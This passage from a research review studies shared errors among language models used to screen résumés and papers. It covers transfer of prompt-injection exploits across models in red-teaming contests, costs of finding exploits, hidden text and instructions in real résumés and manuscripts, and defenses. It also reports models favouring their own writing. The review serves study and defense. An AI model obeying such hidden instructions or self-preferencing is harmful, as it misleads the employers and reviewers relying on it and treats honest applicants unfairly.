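Institutions can also make the same mistakes without sharing a supplier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On a set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

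They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fit the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. They rated a quarter of the pairs themselves and treated any difference between a model's rating and theirs as an error. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. Coming from the same company added only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Some of the 0.65 may come from the human ratings, because when a human rating is off, all the accurate models appear wrong in the same direction. In this test, which is the closest to real screening, buying from a different supplier would have done little to reduce shared errors.

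Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms use one model, 75% of applicants get no interviews. If 20 firms rank applicants at random, 0.3% get none. With 20 firms spread across the 20 models, around 20% still got none, though some of those applicants may have been poor candidates.

A second simulation, in which each firm hired one person, supports the argument that a shared model discourages shopping around. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When all the firms used the same model, sending 30 applications only about doubled the chance of getting a job.

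### Shared weaknesses or hard cases

Models, like the programs in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis, may make the same errors simply because some cases are hard for all of them. Some of the questions that almost every model missed in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* referred to a document the models had not received, and at least one question was flawed. A résumé that leaves out an important fact could mislead unrelated gatekeepers in the same way. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure ignores such differences between questions.

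Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, put this objection to the test on the same two sets of questions. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = Φ(*aθ* + *d*)

Here *θ* is the language model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how much ability matters for that question, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Excess correlation is any correlation this formula doesn't explain. The excess shrank substantially when the formula included differences in question difficulty, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

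However, Jo and colleagues also showed that the adjustment can hide real similarity. When they included only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the excess correlation disappeared. It returned as they added models from other companies. This happens because the method infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If every model were a copy of the same one, each question would look either very easy or very hard, and difficulty would explain all the agreement. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

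They could not decide between the two explanations for the first set of questions, which 72 models had answered. On the second set, 451 mostly open-weight models clustered more by developer and model family than by strength in particular subjects. They concluded that at least some of this similarity was real monoculture.

To get around the problem, Hossain and colleagues studied six leading models but used the mistakes of a separate group of smaller open-weight models to judge which comparisons were hard. Adjusting for difficulty in this way barely changed the average correlation between the leading models' errors on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and lowered it slightly on another (from 0.42 to 0.38). However, the adjustment can't account for cases that are hard only for strong models, and the two groups tended to fail on different cases.

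In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two mistaken models would choose the same wrong answer to a question. Agreement still exceeded this baseline. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.167 for the 20% of pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the least similar 20%. But the baseline assumes that one model's chance of being wrong on a given question doesn't depend on whether the other is wrong, so some of the excess may still reflect hard questions.

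The format of a test can also create agreement. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models came from a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mostly on one small model. Gatekeepers don't choose among lettered options, so tests without lettered options are more relevant. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) tested 15 models on estimating quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.60–0.69 after adjusting for a tendency for errors to vary with the size of the quantity, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

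Hard cases therefore probably account for much, but not all, of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured. Sharing a supplier seems to have a modest effect. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that, on a mix of easier questions, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

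Correlations between pairs can also understate how often many models fail together. Three models that each err half the time, with no correlation between any two, could all err together on anywhere from 0% to 25% of cases. When Chen gave 67 models a set of 330 math problems, all of them failed on 17 (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. The exact ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number of problems.

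### From shared errors to shared exploits

Institutions' decisions can coincide because they share a supplier or because the case is hard. The difference matters to an institution deciding whether to change vendors, but much less to someone looking for an exploit, who can use a weakness that many models share whatever its origin.

High error correlation is a reason to suspect that exploits will transfer, because models that respond to the same features of honest documents may also respond to the same features of dishonest ones. But low correlation is only weak evidence that exploits won't transfer. Suppose two models each wrongly pass 10% of bad documents, independently of each other, except that one trick always fools both. Anyone who knew the trick could get past both models every time. But if it appears in only one bad document in 10,000, it raises the correlation between the models' errors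 from 0 to only about 0.001, a change too small for any of these studies to have detected.

Hossain and colleagues found that when a weakness affects only some of the models on a panel, the measured average correlation can fall while the panel's majority decisions become less reliable. An institution that chose its models for their low average correlation could therefore end up with several that share a serious flaw. To find out whether two gatekeepers share an exploit, someone has to try the same exploit on both.

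## Whether an exploit found on one model works on others

Researchers have run the same exploits on many models, but not on deployed gatekeepers. They tested AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sorting email or editing code, and language models given harmful requests. The results show how exploits transfer between the kinds of models vendors build on, but not how well they transfer between finished screening products.

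### A contest to hijack AI agents

In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan held a three-week public prompt injection contest with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

The contest had 41 scenarios. In each, an agent worked for a user, and the participant controlled one piece of the material the agent read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a file. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without giving the user any sign of it. Gray Swan hid the models' names so participants could not choose targets by reputation.

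The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every draft counted as an attempt, so finding a successful attack took roughly 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in only 13. But successes against every model kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find, even in Opus.

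A buyer can't judge how well a model resists attacks from its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak enough to be due to chance. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more.

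### Uneven transfer

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks once on each of the contest models and two others. They left out scenarios that required image processing for three models that could not process images and for one of the added models. Whether an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally succeeded against.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
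|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Only 44 of the attacks were found on Opus 4.5, so its transfer rates of 44–81% are each uncertain by about 12 to 15 points. Even at the low end, an attack that had beaten the most robust model had a good chance of beating any other. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model, one of the weakest, almost never worked on the most robust ones.

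The top-left figure shows that an attack that had beaten Opus 4.5 once did not always beat it again, so exploits are unreliable even against the same model. It also suggests that, for someone with an exploit for the strongest model, an institution that uses a different model may be nearly as good a target as one that uses the same model.

An earlier Gray Swan contest had produced similar results. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts on 22 models that spring succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). According to the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, 15–50% of attacks transferred, depending on the model. The Decoder reported that techniques that worked on the most secure systems often broke models from other providers too.

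### How much of the unevenness is arithmetic

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which contributed to the analysis, offers a similar explanation in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* for the attacks that worked most widely. But some of the unevenness in how widely attacks work would appear even if there were nothing special about those attacks.

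A smaller experiment makes this easier to see because every model faced the same fixed set of attacks. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 630 combinations of a task and an injection, using copies of popular websites. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked through to a site the attacker controlled.

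| Model | Injections that worked on it | Average share of those that also worked on each other model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 39.1% |

As in the contest, the harder a model was to beat, the better its exploits transferred to other models. Of the 80 injections that beat GPT-5, 89% also beat DeepSeek-R1, while only 26% of the 273 that beat DeepSeek-R1 also beat GPT-5. The same 71 injections beat both models, so the percentages differ only because 71 is divided by 80 in one case and by 273 in the other. When two models face the same attacks and one is beaten by more of them, the transfer rate from the stronger model to the weaker one has to be higher than the rate in the other direction.

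If GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had failed independently, about 35 injections would have beaten both (80 × 273 ÷ 630). The actual number was twice that, close to the maximum possible of 80. So most of the injections that beat GPT-5 also beat DeepSeek-R1, although different companies built the two models.

The results for Llama 4 Maverick also suggest that attacks can transfer well even when the model they were found on lacks strong safety training. It completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks when no attack was present, compared with 89% for GPT-5, so some attacks may have failed because the agent lost track of what it was doing. Yet the few injections that worked on it transferred better than those that worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much more capable agent.

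Some scenarios may also be easier to attack than others, just as some cases are harder than others in the theory of joint failure. All of the main-round attacks that beat Opus 4.5 came from 13 scenarios. If those scenarios were easy, the attacks would do well on other models for that reason alone. Attacks on weaker models covered many scenarios in which nobody had beaten Opus. The cause of the high transfer rates is therefore uncertain, but this matters less to an attacker, who can concentrate on scenarios that are easy on every model.

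### Conditions of the contest

Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organizers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker gets one chance to influence the agent.

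Transfer rates may also be too high because someone who found an idea that worked on one model could adapt it for the others. An attack that eventually beat Opus 4.5 might already have gone through several versions on weaker models, so its success on those models would be expected. Korgul and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their injections in advance and still found the uneven pattern, so shared ideas are unlikely to explain all of it.

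Unlike these participants, an applicant facing a gatekeeper can't see the employer's instructions to the model, and she may learn only whether she got an interview. But her exploit only has to change a score, while the contest usually required a harmful, concealed action. It is therefore hard to say whether success rates would be higher or lower in screening. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found significant vulnerabilities in systems that use language models as evaluators.

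The 13 models also date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. Among the models added for the transfer test, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of Gray Swan's contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported a new version for AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes.

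Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for a contest on 24 models held from November 16 to 27, 2026. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The gap between strong and weak models is at least as wide as it was a year earlier, although the tasks may not be comparable. These success rates are for each model separately, so they don't show whether exploits still transfer in the same uneven way.

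### What weaker models add to a polyculture

If exploits for the strongest model usually work on weaker ones, adding weaker models protects institutions less than the models' differences on honest cases would suggest. Suppose ten institutions all use a model as robust as Opus 4.5. An attacker needs about 200 attempts to find an exploit, which can then work at all ten. If five switch to a model as weak as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker can still start with the strong model and expect the exploit to work on the weak one 44–81% of the time. But the attacker can now also find an exploit for the weak model in about 12 attempts and target only the five institutions that use it.

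Using different models across institutions helps against an attacker who develops exploits on a weak model. Almost none of the exploits for Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and few of those for GPT-5 did. An institution that moves to a stronger model than the others use therefore avoids most of the exploits that work on theirs. The others don't get the same protection, because an exploit for the stronger model will probably work on their models too.

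When a panel requires both models to accept, the weaker model adds some protection, but shared weaknesses remove most of what it would otherwise add. If 44–81% of exploits for the strong model also work on the weak one, an attacker needs to find 1.2 to 2.3 of them, on average, to get one that beats both. In the investment example, this raises the discovery cost from $50,000 to between $62,000 and $114,000. If the exploits were unrelated and only 8.5% of those for the strong model happened to work on the weak one, the attacker would need about 12, at a cost of $590,000.

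Dollar figures for real models are rare, but they suggest that the cost of finding an exploit can differ greatly between models. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each compromised for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

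If an exploit for a gatekeeper cost $300 and earned $50 per decision, it would pay for itself after six decisions, so even a small institution with its own model would be worth attacking. The argument that sharing a model attracts attackers is therefore more relevant to the models that resisted attack. But getting a chatbot to help with a weapon is a different problem from getting an undeserved interview, so the costs may differ.

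These findings don't show that every institution should use the strongest model, because attackers would then gain more by beating it. But a polyculture would give institutions much protection only if its models were all robust and were vulnerable to different exploits. In the contest, no other model resisted more than 56% of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5.

### Counting distinct exploits

The contest's count of 8,648 successful attacks overstates the number of different weaknesses, because some of the attacks were nearly identical. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 attacks with almost the same wording, all from one participant, that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, similarly warns that a larger number of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. To judge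 how exposed a group of institutions is, it helps to know how few distinct exploits would break most of their models.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measure this with systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), the smallest number of exploits that breaks a chosen share of the models (the coverage), divided by the total number of models. Suppose one exploit breaks models A, B and C, and another breaks only D. The first exploit breaks three of the four models, so SAR at 75% coverage is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Breaking all four takes both exploits, so SAR at full coverage is 0.5. The measure needs a stated coverage because an attacker may be satisfied with breaking most of the models. If no set of exploits can reach the chosen coverage, SAR is defined as 1.

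Success rates for individual models may not reveal this kind of exposure at all. Suppose a tester tries four exploits on four models, and each exploit breaks a different model. Every model has an attack success rate of 25%, and SAR at full coverage is 1. If instead one exploit breaks all four models and the other three break none, every model still has a success rate of 25% and the average exploit still breaks one model, but SAR falls to 0.25. Four institutions that each audited their own model would measure the same success rate in both cases, even though an attacker needs four exploits to break all the models in the first case and only one in the second.

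Finding the smallest set of exploits that together break every model is usually impractical, because nobody can list every possible exploit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for one exploit that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. This can use more exploits than necessary. With six models, for example, the search might first find an exploit that breaks A, B, D and E, then need one each for C and F, when one exploit for A, B and C and another for D, E and F would have been enough.

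If every search finds the exploit that breaks the most remaining models, the number of exploits found is provably at most 1 + ln *τ* times the true minimum, where *τ* is the number of models to break. For eight models, this is about three times the minimum. Real searches can also miss exploits, and there is no general limit on the resulting error. The estimates are therefore upper bounds on the number of exploits needed.

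### Distillation and shared weakness

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first applied the measure to small models that recognize handwritten digits. They built three sets of 20 models. The models in the first set differed only in their random starting points, those in the second also differed in training, and those in the third differed in design as well. When the attacker could change images only slightly, breaking the most varied set took substantially more exploits than breaking either of the others. This supports the view that deliberately varying models can make a set of them harder to exploit.

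Distillation removed some of that advantage. After the researchers trained the varied models further on labels from a single teacher, substantially fewer exploits were needed to break 85% of them, although the success rate against individual models hardly changed.

The researchers then tested language models on harmful requests, training them on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then on those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They used one set of eight models from five developers and another of six models, five versions of Alibaba's Qwen and one of Meta's Llama. The table gives the average number of exploits needed over 100 requests.

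| Models to break | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After training on both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 of 8 | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| 6 of 8 | 3.50 | 2.42 | 2.23 |
| 4 of 8 | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| All 6 of 6 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 3 of 6 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

DeepSeek-R1 accounted for most of the difference for the eight models and Claude for the six, so neither teacher was consistently worse. The bottom row also shows that, even before distillation, little more than one exploit on average was enough to break half of the six models, most of which came from one family.

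In a separate set of ten small language models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced SAR at 85% coverage by 15.0% and average individual robustness (the share of attacks that failed) by 5.3%. SAR also began to fall sooner, after about 5% of the training data, compared with 15% for individual robustness. A developer that retested only its own model would therefore have noticed a smaller change, and at a later point in training.

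A change of this size could alter an attacker's decision. In the investment example, a model that handled 600 decisions was worth $30,000 to the attacker, and an exploit cost $50,000 to find. If the eight models were gatekeepers of that size and needed the same numbers of exploits, breaking six of them would earn the attacker about $5,000 before distillation, $59,000 after training on one teacher and $68,000 after both. Breaking all eight would lose $30,000 before distillation, but would earn $36,000 after training on one teacher and $49,000 after both. The number of institutions and the value of each decision stay the same. Distillation is hard to see from outside, so the institutions might not know that anything had changed.

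The experiment is better evidence of the size of the decline than of its cause. Further training can damage a model's safeguards regardless of where the data comes from. If every model becomes easier to break, SAR falls even when the models share no new weakness. Eight unrelated models that every exploit can break have a SAR of 0.125, the lowest possible value. The researchers counted a model as broken if it complied with a harmful request before they had added any exploit, so lost safeguards would lower SAR directly. The six models in the smaller set had no safety training.

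This objection is weaker for the digit models, because their individual success rates hardly changed. For the language models, the researchers would have needed a comparison group trained on the same amount of data from unrelated teachers. If SAR fell just as far in that group, the cause would be the further training, not the shared teacher.

The searches also relied on detailed access to the models, which an applicant facing a commercial gatekeeper would not have. Without it, an applicant might need more exploits than the table suggests, or fail to find some of them.

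## Whether applicants and authors already exploit automated screening

Job applicants and authors have more to lose if they are caught manipulating a model than participants in a security contest, who attack models with permission and for prize money. Their reasons for trying also differ. The documents they submit show how common manipulation is and give some idea of how much manipulators know about the screening model. The most complete records come from hiring.

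### Hidden text in real résumés

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, for text that software can extract but a human reader can't see. The 83,277 résumés from a product that matches applicants to jobs date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several applicant tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

Running their image-comparison detector on every résumé would have cost about $2,680, so for the full count they used a simpler detector that cost about $20. It applies fixed rules to find text that is probably invisible, then uses a language model to judge whether the text was meant to influence screening or resulted from a formatting accident. It flagged 2,030 résumés in total, or 1.19% of those from the matching product and 0.91% of those from the tracking systems.

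To check the count, the researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and read samples by hand. They found real attempts at manipulation in all 100 sampled résumés that both detectors flagged, in 60 of 100 sampled from those that only the cheaper detector flagged, and in 41 of the 85 that only the other flagged. About 86% of the cheaper detector's flags were therefore correct.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but these checks leave room for error in both directions. In the 62,029 résumés, the cheaper detector raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 attempts that only the other detector caught. Correcting for both lowers the rate slightly, from 1.28% to 1.17%. But the researchers read only 100 of the résumés that both detectors had passed, and found no hidden text. If 2% of such résumés contained hidden text, the overall rate would nearly triple, yet a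 sample of 100 would still have a 13% chance of including none of them. The count also leaves out any exploit that isn't hidden.

In the tracking-system data, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 through 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. The number of manipulated résumés in the matching product did grow, because more people applied, but by the end of 2025 the rate in the tracking-system data had returned to its pre-2024 level. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they have no direct evidence for either.

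More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden qualifications, most often lists of skills, but no instructions to the model. Instructions appeared in roughly one résumé in 900 from the matching product and one in 2,500 from the tracking systems. Applicants were already hiding qualifications in 2019, when the target was probably an ordinary keyword search.

An applicant doesn't need to know anything about the employer's model to hide a list of skills in a résumé, and the list might help in almost any system that compares résumés with job requirements, whoever built it. Researchers can also tune an attack to a particular model, which often produces text that makes no sense to a human reader, but Zhang and colleagues found no examples of such attacks. Of the few résumés that contained instructions, about 60% combined several known techniques, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as hedging.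 Someone who had tested a trick on the employer's model would have less need to hedge.

These findings weaken the claim that attackers study a particular gatekeeper, but they don't rule it out. A skilled attacker would have good reason to avoid hidden text, and this search would miss an exploit that didn't use it.

Personal stakes may explain more than the choice of model does. Entry-level and executive candidates hid text more often than average, and managers did so least often. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to competition for first jobs and the high stakes of executive appointments. Technology candidates accounted for the most manipulated résumés, but their rate was close to average, even though they might be expected to know the most about language models.

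### How well the tricks work on screening models

The hireEZ records don't include hiring decisions, so they can't show whether the hidden text helped anyone. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested similar tricks on 150 pairs of real job postings and LinkedIn profiles. Each model rated a candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if the rating went up. The table gives some success rates for models without added protection.

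| Model and setting | Hidden keywords | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 83% |

Of the four kinds of attack tested, hidden keywords most closely match what real applicants do, and they were usually the least effective. They succeeded 7–23% of the time in ten of the 12 combinations of model and setting, while the most effective kind overall succeeded 33–98% of the time in the same ten. Applicants therefore seem to prefer a method that is weak, at least when a model reads the whole résumé. Hidden keywords may work better than this test suggests in a system that first sorts the résumé into fields.

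In the two rows for GPT-5 mini, hidden keywords worked ten times as often at the minimal reasoning setting as at the high one. Two employers could therefore license the same model and have very different exposure because one chose the faster, minimal setting. A vendor that switched all its clients to that setting to save money could expose them all on the same day.

Some of the variation in attack success between models comes from how leniently they rate candidates, not how well they resist attack. A candidate already rated a strong match can't move up, so an attack has less room to succeed against a lenient model. When Mu and colleagues compared three models on 463 unaltered pairs, a small DeepSeek model rated 80.3% of candidates as a potential or strong match, compared with 19.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

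All three models gave the same rating in just 20.7% of cases, and Mu and colleagues conclude that an applicant's result depends heavily on which model an employer chooses. This is mostly because some models are stricter than others. The DeepSeek model accepted 80.3% of candidates and the Gemini model 19.9%, so they could have reached the same yes-or-no verdict on at most 39.6% of candidates. They did so on 38.7%, and the DeepSeek model accepted about 98% of the people the Gemini model accepted. A manipulated résumé that gets past the stricter of two such models will therefore probably get past the other.

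*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) more recently found similar variation. The study placed instructions in synthetic résumés for 14 jobs and gave them to four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. The models' compliance with the instructions reached about 96% without safeguards, and safeguards could bring it below 6%. Their effectiveness varied by model. A warning to treat the résumé only as evidence stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B, while Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying under a more elaborate safeguard.

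Roy and colleagues also compared the models' decisions with their stated reasons. The attacks, which included requests from unauthorized staff as well as instructions in résumés, reversed a decision 93 times. In all 93 cases, the stated reasons contained a new error or contradiction, compared with 8 of the 2,098 cases in which the decision stayed the same. The study did not test attackers who revise their instructions after a failure, so determined applicants might do better than these results suggest.

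Defenses can also hurt honest applicants. The strongest combination that Mu and colleagues tried reduced attack success by an average of 26 percentage points, but it also reduced the acceptance rate for unaltered candidates from 46.2% to 26.8%.

An applicant who copies a known trick can't predict whether it has a 7% or a 94% chance of working. But copying it takes almost no effort, so someone who doesn't expect to get caught may think it worth trying even at 7%. The investment inequality implies that a trick this easy is worth trying whether one employer uses the model or a thousand do.

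### Writing with the employer's model

Applicants can also influence a screening model without hiding anything, through their choice of writing assistant. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were widely used and had several models rewrite only the summary at the top. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

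Most of the models strongly favored their own writing. Adjusted for quality, the larger models' bias was 67–82%, on a measure where zero means no preference. The preference was weaker but generally remained when the models only polished the applicant's own summary.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each round, ten summaries competed for four places, half of them written by people and half by the screening model. The model's summaries were 23–60% more likely to make the shortlist than the human versions. This implies that an applicant who used the employer's model had about a 44–49% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 31–36% for an equally qualified applicant who wrote her own summary.

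This gives applicants a reason to guess which model an employer uses. If many employers use the same one, one correct guess improves many applications, and applicants can compare results to find out which guess was right. Matching the employer's model counts as an exploit in the sense used here because it raises a rating without adding merit. But it may involve no dishonesty, and someone who happened to use the right chatbot would benefit without knowing it.

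Most of that advantage, however, comes from using AI at all. When Xu and colleagues had models choose between their own summaries and another model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, made this second comparison on a much larger scale and with newer models. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the results from 1 to 10. When the evaluators were given only the letters, their rankings of which models wrote the best ones largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.63.

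Adding the candidate's CV reduced both the agreement (to 0.27) and the size of the differences. Letters by the most favored models then scored only 0.12 points above average. An evaluator's preference for its own letters was at most 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. When the evaluators saw only the CVs, they scored strong candidates an average of 2.25 points higher than moderate ones. Guessing the screener correctly therefore gained an applicant at most about a tenth of the difference between a strong candidate and a moderate one.

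Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues calculated what would happen if all the strong candidates used one writing model and all the moderate ones used another. In the worst pairing, the strong candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and the moderate candidates used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the difference in writing models, and random variation in the scores displaced about two more. In a real applicant pool, both groups would use a mix of writing models, so the effect would normally be smaller.

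The results also suggest that an applicant doesn't need to know which model screens her application. She could gain some of the advantage by writing her letter with a model whose output most evaluators rate highly. Pagan and colleagues attribute the evaluators' preferences mainly to ordinary features of the writing, such as readability and closeness to the job advertisement, and find little evidence that a letter's origin otherwise affects its rating. If different screening models reward the same features, switching vendors would do little to remove the advantage.

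### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public site for research papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the site for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than *Nikkei Asia* had. The instructions ranged from simple requests for a positive review to detailed guidance on evaluating the paper.

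Eighteen papers is a tiny number, but nobody knows how many more there were, because a search for typical phrases misses unusual ones. Lin also points out that authors could include an instruction in the version they submit for review and remove it before making the paper public. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 1% that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés, since they examined the documents applicants actually submitted.

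Conferences disagreed about whether reviewers should use AI. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI conferences NeurIPS and CVPR prohibited reviewers in 2025 from giving any submission to a language model, and that NeurIPS adopted penalties for reviewers who did. ICLR and AAAI, however, were adding language models to their review processes. In ICLR's trial, reviewers could get AI feedback on their drafts, and 27% of them revised their reviews.

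Rules about hiding instructions in papers were less common. Many conferences and publishers did not explicitly treat such instructions as misconduct or as a reason to reject a paper without review, according to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). ICLR then explicitly prohibited manipulative instructions for its 2026 conference, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025).

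Some authors hide instructions for reasons other than getting a better review. Collu and colleagues describe authors who might want to stop a reviewer from using a chatbot, or to detect when a reviewer has used one. Some commentators have justified even hidden requests for praise as self-defense against reviewers who break the rules. A count of papers with hidden text would therefore overstate the number of authors seeking an undeserved acceptance.

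An instruction to an AI reviewer works only if someone gives the paper to a model. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews at one ICLR conference. At that rate, if a paper has four reviewers who decide independently whether to use AI, there is about a 50% chance that at least one does. Many of these reviewers may have used AI only to polish their own writing, in which case the model never received the paper.

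### Why the tests disagree

Keuper found that a simple hidden instruction could be extremely effective. He had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, with and without an added sentence asking for high scores. But Collu and colleagues tested five instructions that authors had actually used and found no measurable effect on ratings. They placed the instructions in two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for reviews, using four different requests and repeating each one ten times.

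Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini review 1,441 papers and found that general instructions raised the ratings only modestly, while instructions aimed at specific parts of the review form had a large effect.

| Test | Model | Ratings without an instruction | Ratings with a general instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | GPT-5 mini | 54% favorable | 100% favorable |
| Keuper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% favorable | 100% favorable |
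| Keuper | Llama 3.1 70B | 14% favorable | 17% favorable |
| Collu and colleagues, first trial | GPT-4o | 8.0 and 8.3 out of 10 | 8.0 and 8.7 out of 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | too high for weak papers, closer to human ratings for strong ones | slightly higher |

Part of the disagreement comes from how favorable the reviews were to begin with. Human reviewers gave favorable ratings 43% of the time in Keuper's sample. Before he added a request for praise, four of his ten models did so at least 94% of the time and a fifth did so 89% of the time, so the request had little room to increase those rates. GPT-4o's ratings were also high in the test by Collu and colleagues, averaging at least 8 out of 10 for papers that ICLR had rejected.

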